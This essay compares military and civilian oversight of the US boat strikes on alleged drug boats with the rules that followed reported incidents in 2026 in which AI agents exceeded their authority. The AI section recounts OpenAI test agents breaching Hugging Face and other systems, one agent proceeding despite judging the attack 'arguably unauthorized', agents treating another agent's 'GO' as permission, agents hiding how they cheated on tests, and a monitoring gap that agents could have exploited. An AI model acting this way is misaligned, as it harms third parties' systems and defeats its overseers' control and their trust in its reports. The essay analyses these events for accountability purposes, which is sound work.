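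Hegseth gave his own account the next day, saying that he authorised the operation and watched it live, but that "a couple of hours" passed before he learned of the second strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Hegseth cites ‘fog of war’ in defending follow-on strike*, 2025). He also said that he "didn't personally see survivors" and had left the room by then, according to The Intercept (2025).

On 4 December Bradley briefed lawmakers behind closed doors, and they watched the video. This Is Tucson quotes the differing accounts of the order they gave afterwards. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Bradley was "very clear" that nobody had ordered him to give no quarter or to kill them all. Representative Adam Smith said the order was basically to destroy the drugs and "kill the 11 people on the boat".

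Both men could be right, because an order to kill 11 people with a missile does not specify what to do if two survive. One officer might think he had carried out the order once the missile hit, and another might think it still applied while anyone was alive.

The law on attacking survivors is clearer than what was ordered. Legal experts told PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) that attacking the survivors would have been a crime. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Bradley reportedly argued in his defence that the two men and the remains of their boat still posed a threat. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had seen the same video and described two people "in clear distress, without any means of locomotion", according to Michigan Public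 (2025).

| Claim | Who makes it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A second strike killed two survivors | Hegseth and the White House | Undisputed |
| The military knew there were survivors | Two people who spoke to the Associated Press | Bradley's reported defence implies that he knew |
| The survivors still posed a threat | Bradley, according to unnamed sources | Democrats who saw the video dispute it |
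| Hegseth ordered forces to kill everyone | The Post's sources | The White House denies it, and no inquiry has publicly found it true |
| The second strike was a crime | Outside legal experts | Two Republican committee chairmen disagree, and no court is known to have ruled |

None of these accounts makes the second strike clearly unauthorised. If Hegseth ordered the force to leave no survivors, the strike was authorised, but the order was unlawful. If Bradley decided alone, he may still have been using authority Hegseth had given him. The written execute orders, which start an operation and set its terms, might show whether the strike was authorised.

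### Which civilians gained?

| Civilians | Information | Power to approve | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Little that was new | No change | Already had it |
| Defense secretary | Little that was new | No change | Already had it |
| Congress | Briefings and the video | None | A hold on travel money and a failed impeachment |
| Courts | Possibly some through a lawsuit | None | No known ruling |
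| Public | The second strike and rival accounts of it | None | Elections |

President Trump and Hegseth learned very little from the exposure. Hegseth has said he knew about the second strike within hours, almost three months before the White House confirmed it. Both men could already approve strikes and discipline officers. There is no sign that they disciplined anyone, and the White House defended the attack as lawful.

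Congress learned the most. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025) reports that after the first briefings, Hegseth agreed to show the unedited video to all members of the two armed services committees, but again refused to distribute it more widely. Senate Republicans blocked a bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, that would have given the footage to every member of Congress within 10 days and to the public within 15.

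The inquiries were short. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said in December that he was closing his because members had questioned the officers involved and the operation had followed a "lawful process". A day later his Senate counterpart, Roger Wicker, said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes". The Daily Herald reports both decisions. In the full statement from his office, Wicker stresses that service members often have to decide quickly and that they acted on legal advice. The public cannot examine the evidence behind the chairmen's conclusions, and neither chairman published detailed findings.

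#### The secretary's travel budget

Congress did use its control of funding to seek records of the strikes. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he provided the orders behind the strikes, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). According to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, he also had to provide unredacted videos of every strike in Latin America.

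It is unclear whether he complied in full. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate committee proposed holding back 75 per cent and again asked for unedited videos, this time along with the Minab investigation. The second request suggests that senators had not received everything they wanted, though it may also cover strikes since the first request. The House draft had no matching cut, and the final bill was still unresolved in mid-November.

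The condition was fairly well defined, since committee members could check whether a video had arrived, but it only required information. Hegseth could lose the money and continue the campaign, and about 150 more people died in the strikes after the act became law. The 1973 ban on bombing Cambodia was much stronger because it cut off money for the fighting itself. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, has proposed a similar funding cutoff for the boat strikes. She would also amend the main law on drug smuggling at sea to state that calling someone a terrorist does not justify lethal force.

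Even a stronger statute might not be enough. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* describes an administration that has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power through some parts of the 2026 act and has refused to follow others. Congress then has to rely on hearings, impeachment and its control of funding.

The House blocked an attempt to impeach Hegseth on 10 November 2026. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had introduced eight articles of impeachment the day before, covering the boat strikes and the fighting in Iran and Yemen. *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026) reports that Hegseth called the boat strikes lawful and successful and said he would carry out the missions again.

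After the election, Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will be able to issue subpoenas. This may matter more than any evidence that exposure has given Congress so far. Smith, who expects to lead the House committee, has promised to investigate the strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). Members of both parties saw the same video in 2025, but the Republican chairman closed his inquiry while Democrats asked for more.

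#### Judges and voters

Seventeen Ecuadorian fishermen who survived attacks at sea have sued the United States over three strikes. The administration has never publicly claimed responsibility for those strikes, so the fishermen may first have to prove who attacked them. The Justice Department's opinion defending the boat campaign is also still secret, so outsiders have to guess at the legal argument they are trying to rebut.

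The public sees what the military chooses to post, usually a few seconds of video of a boat exploding. Voters punished the president's party in November 2026, but they were also judging the Iran war and much else, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about one strike.

### Did the rules on survivors change?

The military's treatment of strike survivors did change in practice. After a strike in the eastern Pacific on 26 May 2026 left two survivors, Southern Command said it had "immediately notified" the Coast Guard to start a search, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). But the Navy had already picked up two survivors of another strike in October 2025, six weeks before the Post's report, and the administration sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Someone in the chain of command seems to have changed course before the public knew there was a problem.

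No new written rule on survivors has become public, so outsiders applying the four-point test cannot tell whether crews must now rescue survivors or whether commanders choose to have them rescued. A later commander could more easily end the rescues if no order requires them.

The Pentagon's inspector general opened a related review in May 2026, the *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle*. The memo announcing it limits the review to whether units followed the military's six-phase targeting process, from the commander's intent to the assessment afterwards. Newsday (2026) reports that the review has no deadline and will not consider whether the strikes were legal; a strike could be criminal even if the unit followed the process correctly.

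### Should civilians interfere?

Samuel Huntington gave the classic case for restraint in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that politicians should decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and that professional officers should decide how. In return for this independence, officers stay out of politics. Huntington called this objective control and contrasted it with subjective control, in which civilian groups increase their own power over the military by making it share their politics. He thought subjective control was dangerous because the groups would compete to use the officers against one another.

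Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer may warn that a policy is foolish, and may know far more about the subject, but elected leaders decide which risks to take because they have to answer to voters for them. By this reasoning, Laird was entitled to refuse strikes on North Vietnamese radars even if refusing meant losing aircraft.

Huntington and Feaver disagree less about exposure than they first appear to. Huntington expected officers to obey, so his theory does not justify Lavelle's conduct, though it supports Lavelle's complaint that officials in Washington should not have been deciding which radars a pilot could hit. Feaver's principle does not excuse unlawful orders, since civilians have no right to order a crime.

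Neither theory explains much about disagreements among civilians. Bradley answered to Hegseth and Trump, and there is no evidence that he defied them. If civilian control means only that officers obey the president, the second strike showed no failure of it, whoever gave the order. Those who gained from exposure were legislators, who had funded the operation and did not know what had happened in it.

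#### Hindsight and micromanagement

Critics of exposure worry that it draws politicians into tactical decisions. A committee reviewing a video later can condemn a choice that an officer made under pressure, and the officer's successors may then refer every difficult case to Washington. This is a real danger, as the refusals of artillery at Ganjgal suggest. But politicians who ask about details do not always do harm. Eliot Cohen argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that successful wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill constantly questioned their generals about such details.

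In the boat case, the complaint about micromanagement is premature. Congress has asked to see videos and orders after the strikes, not to approve targets. The secretary was also already authorising strikes himself.

#### Unspoken instructions

A better objection is that the wrong person is punished after exposure. A superior can hint at what he wants, and the officer who acts on the hint has no written order to show an inspector. Lavelle lost his command even though Nixon had privately wanted a looser rule. In its statement of 1 December, the White House defended the second strike but made clear that the decision was Bradley's, which left him similarly vulnerable.

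Inquiries should examine the superiors of the officer who gave the final order, because an inquiry that stops at that officer will always favour superiors who avoid putting instructions in writing. Congress was right to ask for the execute orders as well as the video, though those orders would not include a spoken directive like the one the Post described.

#### When superiors are complicit

Defenders of exposure reply that it may be the only check left when the people at the top approved the act. The secret bombing of Cambodia supports them, because the chain of command that should have caught the false records had designed them. The boat case partly supports them, because the White House confirmed the second strike only after a newspaper reported it, and the inspector general's review came eight months after the attack and left out the main legal question.

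Internal checks exist alongside public exposure. Officers can object, ask for a ruling or refuse an unlawful order, and the survivors of October 2025 owed their rescue to someone inside the system. But these checks depend on officers who are willing to risk their careers, and War on the Rocks reports that the administration has removed senior civilian and military leaders at an unprecedented pace. An officer who thinks promotion depends on political loyalty has less reason to object in private, which makes outside exposure more important but also less likely.

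### Fewer reporters in the building

Officials can also respond to exposure by making further exposure harder. Hegseth first limited reporters' movements inside the Pentagon in May 2025. In June, news organisations reported an early intelligence assessment that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had done less damage than he and Trump claimed. The department then adopted stricter rules, under which reporters could lose their passes if they "solicited" or obtained information that officials had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified.

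More than 30 news organisations refused to sign. On 15 October 2025 dozens of journalists handed in their badges and left. FIRE's *Pete Hegseth wants the Pentagon press corps on a leash*, by a free-speech group that opposes the policy, sets out what followed in court:

- On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled, in a suit by the *New York Times*, that the policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments. He found that officials had adopted it to discourage unfavourable coverage, and he ordered them to restore the paper's passes.
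- Three days later the Pentagon issued an interim policy. It moved reporters' desks to an annex outside the building and required an escort for anyone who went in.
- On 9 April Friedman ruled that parts of the interim policy broke his first order. The *Times* later brought a second suit.
- In July an appeals court voted 2–1 to leave the escort rule in force for the time being, as CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* reports.

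The appeals court heard further argument on 16 November. One judge told the government's lawyers that the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*). No decision had been reported by the start of December.

The interim policy replaced the ban on "soliciting" unauthorised disclosures with a ban on "intentionally encouraging, inducing, or requesting" them, but the new wording still leaves unclear what reporters may ask. A reporter who asks a colonel why a convoy was late has requested information, and she may not know whether he has permission to answer. The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to protect secrets and control access to its building, but they don't justify penalising reporters for asking about unclassified matters.

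Judges have had far more influence here than over the boat strikes. The *Times* could show a court a written policy and a confiscated pass, but missile strikes often kill the people best placed to challenge them.

So far the restrictions have not stopped major disclosures. The Post, which was among the organisations that left the Pentagon in October 2025, published its report on the second strike six weeks later. The effect on smaller stories could be worse, since many begin with chance conversations in corridors, but nobody can count unwritten articles. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in August 2026 to restore press access, according to Raw Story's *‘Not wise’: Republican breaks ranks to fight Pentagon press crackdown* (2026).

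### Senators at the gate

The reports that the Pentagon turned senators away from bases in the Gulf are credible. On 8 October 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage* that Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had been unable to visit Al Udeid air base in Qatar. In November, The Atlantic reported that Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had been similarly refused at around the same time. Murphy has described his experience publicly, but Ernst did not respond when Fortune asked about hers.

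A written policy supports their accounts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases*, quotes a March 2026 memo in which Hegseth set out to "further discourage" congressional visits to Central Command's region. The department would not support any trip without his approval, a higher level of approval than before. The passages Rogelberg quotes include no criteria for granting it. The policy is not a complete ban, but it has nearly the same effect on a senator whom Hegseth refuses.

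Murphy says the Pentagon is refusing visits to hide the damage and cost of the war. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute, a research group, points out that visitors to a combat zone use aircraft, guards and staff that commanders may need. She notes that the limits stayed in place after the main operation ended in May, according to UA.News' *Pentagon restricts US lawmakers’ trips to bases in Persian Gulf*. The security argument was strong in March and weaker by October, though some fighting continued. Murphy's charge goes further than the evidence, but Hegseth also withheld information from the Congressional Budget Office when it updated its estimate of the war's cost in September.

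Visits help legislators oversee the military by letting them hear from people below the top ranks. Five senators toured war zones for 65 days in 1943. Evelyn Farkas, a former Pentagon official and Senate Armed Services Committee staffer, recalls a trip during the Iraq war that led Congress to speed up production of vehicles better able to withstand roadside bombs.

### What protects a service member who reports to Congress?

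Soldiers can also contact Congress on their own initiative. Under section 1034 of Title 10 of the US Code, nobody may stop a service member from communicating with a member of Congress or an inspector general, unless the communication is itself unlawful. The first version dates from 1951, so Sergeant Franks had a legal right to write to Senator Hughes.

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 added a ban on reprisals. A commander may not respond to a protected report with a poor rating, a blocked promotion or a punitive transfer, or threaten any of them. It now also covers complaints to superiors about suspected breaches of law. Today, Major Knight would have grounds for a complaint about his poor ratings.

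Service members punished for reporting unauthorised activity would find it hard to win a reprisal complaint. They would have a year to go to an inspector general, who is supposed to report within 180 days. If the inspector found a reprisal, the secretary of their service would decide on a remedy, and a board could correct their records. Courts have generally held that the law gives service members no right to sue. Their protection therefore depends heavily on the department whose conduct they reported.

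The law does not protect disclosures to the press, including any that serving officers made to the Post about the second strike, although the Post's report led to far more scrutiny than the administration had offered. A service member can take a classified document to a committee through secure channels, but sending it to a newspaper may be a crime even if it contains an unlawful order.

Major Stephen Ramsbottom used the protected route in November 2026 to send both armed services committees a complaint alleging that senior officials had ignored warnings about the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. He had survived an Iranian drone attack there on 1 March that killed six American soldiers. According to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked Hegseth for a classified briefing and the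 site's security assessments after reading the complaint. As the senior minority member of his investigations subcommittee, Blumenthal could request the assessments but could not subpoena them on his own.

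## What rules followed when AI agents were found acting outside their authority?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the following months, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice, cut off their internet access during training, and gave outside evaluators access to its labs. Most of these measures prohibited more actions or made violations easier to detect, but few defined what an agent was allowed to do.

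### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Other disclosures followed until November.

- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
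- 21 July: OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack. Its staff had made the connection the day before.
- 30 July: Anthropic, a rival company, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published their own.
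- Early September: Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it.
- 16 September: OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents, along with six more cases.
- 25 September: OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.
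- 16 November: California sued OpenAI.

The admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack also included the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Hugging Face knew that nobody was allowed to break into its servers, whereas outsiders judging an air strike would need to see secret orders to know whether it was authorised. Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to complain, therefore works better for computer intrusions than for secret bombing. But it only works if someone notices the intrusion, and a dormant wiki has few users who could notice and report one.

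OpenAI had warnings of its own before the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. According to the longer technical report that OpenAI published on the same day as that paper, the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack began within days.

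The 91-page independent report contains little about these earlier warnings. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account for the earlier weeks, when somebody might have prevented the attack.

### Did the agents know their limits?

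An armed force orders a pilot not to cross a line that his aircraft could easily cross. OpenAI relied more on containment, running its tests in sandboxes, which are computers isolated from other systems. It also gave the models lighter and more general instructions than its customers' versions receive, so when the containment failed, the agents had little guidance on where to stop.

Unclear instructions are a more likely cause of some incidents than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in its account of the tests that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute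 identified as a possible contributing cause. The agents' position was roughly similar to that of the Canadian soldiers in Somalia, whose rules did not cover a fleeing thief.

At least some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were probably exceeding their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in reasoning that OpenAI published, but carried on. Others read the same plans and declined to take part. One agent hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, although the second had no power to give it. General Abrams made a similar mistake about his own authority when he approved the strike on the Moc Chau radar, although he was the other officers' superior.

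The test also rewarded persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that appeared impossible. Lavelle's superiors had put him under loosely similar pressure to get more out of his existing authority, but he could have told them that the job was impossible under the rules, whereas the agents' training had given them little reason to say so.

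Better instructions might have helped a lot. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. When it added the instructions and control software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate fell more than a hundredfold. The technical report describes similar, preliminary results with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, whose instructions tell the model to stay within bounds. This is the best evidence that telling an agent its limits affects what it does. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the results do not show how much the wording contributed.

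### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that immediately after the incident the company paused research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided what could resume, one type of work at a time. The company also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

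The Hugging Face attack was one reason for OpenAI's new safeguards. Another was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had an interest in presenting the changes as planned, but its explanation is plausible, because a more capable model would have needed stronger containment even if no agent had attacked anyone.

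Public exposure may not have caused OpenAI's September pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. But in an October statement, quoted in *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026), OpenAI said it paused after a model found a way onto the internet on 20 September, five days before the public heard about the government sites. If so, another containment failure caused the pause, and publicity at most affected when OpenAI announced it. Training resumed on 1 October.

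A pause is the strictest possible rule while it lasts, because it permits nothing. Africa Command's halt to capture-or-kill missions after the Niger ambush worked the same way. Neither OpenAI's pauses nor Africa Command's halt established on its own which activities would be acceptable afterwards. But OpenAI used its pauses to write new rules, and could finish some of them within weeks because it controlled the tests and the computers and did not need a vote in Congress.

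#### No live internet

The clearest of these rules bars the most advanced models from the live internet during training. They use saved copies of web pages instead, and may communicate only with authorised agents. An engineer can check most cases without judging what an agent intended, much as a commander could apply the 1973 bombing ban by looking at a map. The October rule is stricter and better defined than OpenAI's August policy, which still allowed some lower-risk research to fetch live pages, case by case, through a controlled service.

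OpenAI's ban on internet access is less clear about tests than about training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which leaves room for some tests to use it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. OpenAI also said that the ban would last until better safeguards justified wider access, but it did not describe those safeguards, so an official who wants to lift the ban will have to decide whether they are good enough.

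The ban on internet access in the laboratory also leaves undecided what an agent may do online for a customer. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and use apps, which they cannot do offline. A customer who asks an agent to find the cheapest flight has probably authorised it to visit airlines' websites. Whether the agent may also open an account with an airline to see a lower price depends on what the customer meant.

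### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI had not run its most useful monitoring system on the tests that led to the attack. The system checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of theft, deception or unauthorised access. Since August, OpenAI has required it for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The requirement also covers all other work in which Astra uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

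The requirement defines which work OpenAI must monitor, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company revised the system after learning what the agents had done, so this may not show how well the system would detect a different kind of incident.

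The rule on responding to alerts does more to define authority. For the most severe alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore no longer have to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it.

The new rule does not clearly settle whether staff should pause a test after an alert like the one on 27 June. That alert was not false, since staff had traced real suspicious activity to a test. They would now be expected to pause the test if OpenAI ranked such an alert among the most severe, but in August the company was still developing its system for ranking alerts. Its technical report also promised to clarify who could pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart, but did not name those people.

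Monitoring also depends on a record that people can read and trust. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony on this problem from two heads of AI research groups. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the hearing on 30 September that agents had spent days trying to conceal how they were cheating on the tests, much as false reports had hidden Lavelle's strikes. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, said that the reasoning of one OpenAI model in 2025 was already not fully understandable to humans and that he knew of no reliable technical solution. Apollo conducts and sells evaluations of such models, so Hobbhahn has an interest in the problem, but OpenAI's safeguards do rely heavily on written reasoning.

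METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. By 22 October the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

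### A rule on disclosure

Public exposure most clearly affected OpenAI's rules on what it discloses. When Reuters reported the hijacking of the German wiki, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to develop criteria for cases that fell short of a security breach, and published them on 16 September, within weeks of the Reuters report. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

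Under the new process, any employee can flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams. They then put it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- For cases that are ready to disclose, the company aims to publish within six business days.
- For cases that need a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
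- For complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify other organisations, there is no fixed deadline.

The rule is better defined for simple cases than for serious ones. Suppose an agent uploads a customer's file to a public website, and nobody knows whether anyone has downloaded it. The need to notify the customer could put the case on the slow track, where it might stay for months without anyone missing a deadline. The rule could have required a short first notice by a fixed deadline, like the 48-hour report in the War Powers Resolution, with a full report to follow when it was ready. That would still have given investigators the extra time they need to understand complex incidents.

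OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI said it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government, and wanted other developers, researchers and regulators to help write more objective criteria. Until those criteria exist, each company can largely decide for itself what counts as an incident.

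### A model held back and a halt at Anthropic

In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision addressed authority more directly than the others, since it made staying within scope a condition of release. But engineers can't tell from a decision about one model how reliable the next one has to be. A model that exceeded its scope in one test out of 10,000 might be safe enough to summarise documents but too dangerous to run a power station.

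Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The halt made sense because its breaches had happened in misconfigured tests, but the company learned less about what its models could do while the tests were suspended. A lasting rule would have to specify who checks the configuration before a test begins and which systems the agents may attack.

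### Letting outsiders in

In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four groups that evaluate AI systems. ITPro sets out their work:

- Apollo is to test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is to look for gaps in the company's own tests of how well models follow its intentions.
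- Goodfire is to analyse models while they are training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

Depending on the task, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and internal documents. METR and Redwood had much narrower access when they studied one week in July. If OpenAI ignores its own alerts, the public could now learn of it from an evaluator's report without waiting for a victim to complain. The agreements therefore add some active inspection, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "police patrol" oversight in their work on Congress, to a system that relies on complaints, which they called "fire alarms".

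OpenAI chose the evaluators, however, and the agreements, as ITPro describes them, give them access but no power to stop a training run. This puts them in much the same position as the Pentagon's civilian-harm advisers. A future management could end the arrangement, and without a statute there would be even less to prevent that than there was at the Pentagon. Still, OpenAI has promised outsiders the evidence they need to embarrass it, which goes further than another internal committee would have.

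| Response | Does it name what is allowed? | Who decides? | Does it settle borderline cases? | What must be reported? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No | OpenAI | No | Nothing new | Forbids more |
| No internet in training | Yes, saved pages and authorised agents | OpenAI | Training yes, tests partly | Attempts to get around controls trigger alerts | Forbids more and is better defined |
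| Monitoring and 30-minute rule | No | Staff can pause a run | Partly | Internal alerts | Improves detection |
| Disclosure framework | No | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | Partly | Simple cases within 6 or 12 business days | Improves reporting |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No | OpenAI | No | Nothing new | Forbids one release |
| Four outside evaluators | No | OpenAI grants access | No | Public findings | Improves detection |
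| Anthropic's halt | No | Anthropic | No | Nothing new | Forbids more |

On the four-point test, OpenAI's rules are strongest on what must be reported and weakest on what an agent may do. To address the weakness, the company is building training exercises that reward agents for staying within their original task and permissions, distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents, and stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken. This training could do more to define scope than another barrier would, provided that someone has set the permissions properly.

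### Senators, an accord and two lawsuits

Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, chaired the hearing on 30 September. He said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had declined to testify. Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that about 700 of them helped compromise Hugging Face. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many other incidents might never become public.

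Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that criminal laws are hard to apply because they traditionally require proof of human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay whether or not it was at fault. This would give the company a strong financial reason to define an agent's scope, though the rule itself would not define it. It would also avoid long arguments about what the engineers meant to allow.

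Other senators feared stricter rules would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let agents operate unchecked. Gallego's point is reasonable for domestic control, but a government could restrict agents at home and still develop more capable ones for its own use. A rule limiting which computers an agent may enter need not slow research as much as a pause would.

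On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding. It has had some effect, because OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced the four evaluators. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the incidents and had already commissioned outside research, so it might have made similar agreements without the accord.

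#### What would a court order?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Liu, but acknowledged the breach was serious.

Such an order would clearly have prohibited the Hugging Face attack, but it might not settle whether the incidents on government websites were allowed. In the case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, agents collected information that was already public and posted it elsewhere, which exceeded the authority OpenAI had given them. Reading a public page does not normally require special permission, so they did not obviously exceed what the website allowed. A rule on scope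 has to cover both the systems an agent may enter and what it may do with the information it finds there.

In California's broader lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about their safety and obstructed his investigation. The complaint relies on state unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim over conduct that harms the public. California wants financial penalties and changes to the company's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

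Bonta's office says the Hugging Face attack was one of "at least 80 cyber incidents" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least that many times during testing. The figure is an allegation that no court had tested when he filed the suit. It also depends on what counts as losing control, which could range from uploading a file without permission to breaking into a company. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two figures are compatible because a single incident can affect several organisations.

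OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a fuller statement, which The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reproduces in part, he pointed to the technical and independent reports, the organisations OpenAI had notified and its new safeguards. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general. In its complaint, the state disputes how helpful OpenAI has been, saying the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

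Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. That could be a good reason for California to write rules for the whole industry, but it does not refute the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings about its own agents. The lawsuit may reveal who received those warnings and why the tests continued. A settlement could also let a judge enforce some of OpenAI's voluntary measures.

### Where the military comparison fails

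These incidents mostly happened in company tests, and no public chain of command had authorised them. The commander of a US air strike answers to the defense secretary and the president, and Congress funds the strike. OpenAI set its agents' limits, investigated breaches and decided when to resume. According to its technical report, an internal safety group advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. These bodies may be useful, but voters cannot replace their members. An OpenAI agent that acts without authority exceeds a private company's permission, and it is possible that no civilian official knew about the test.

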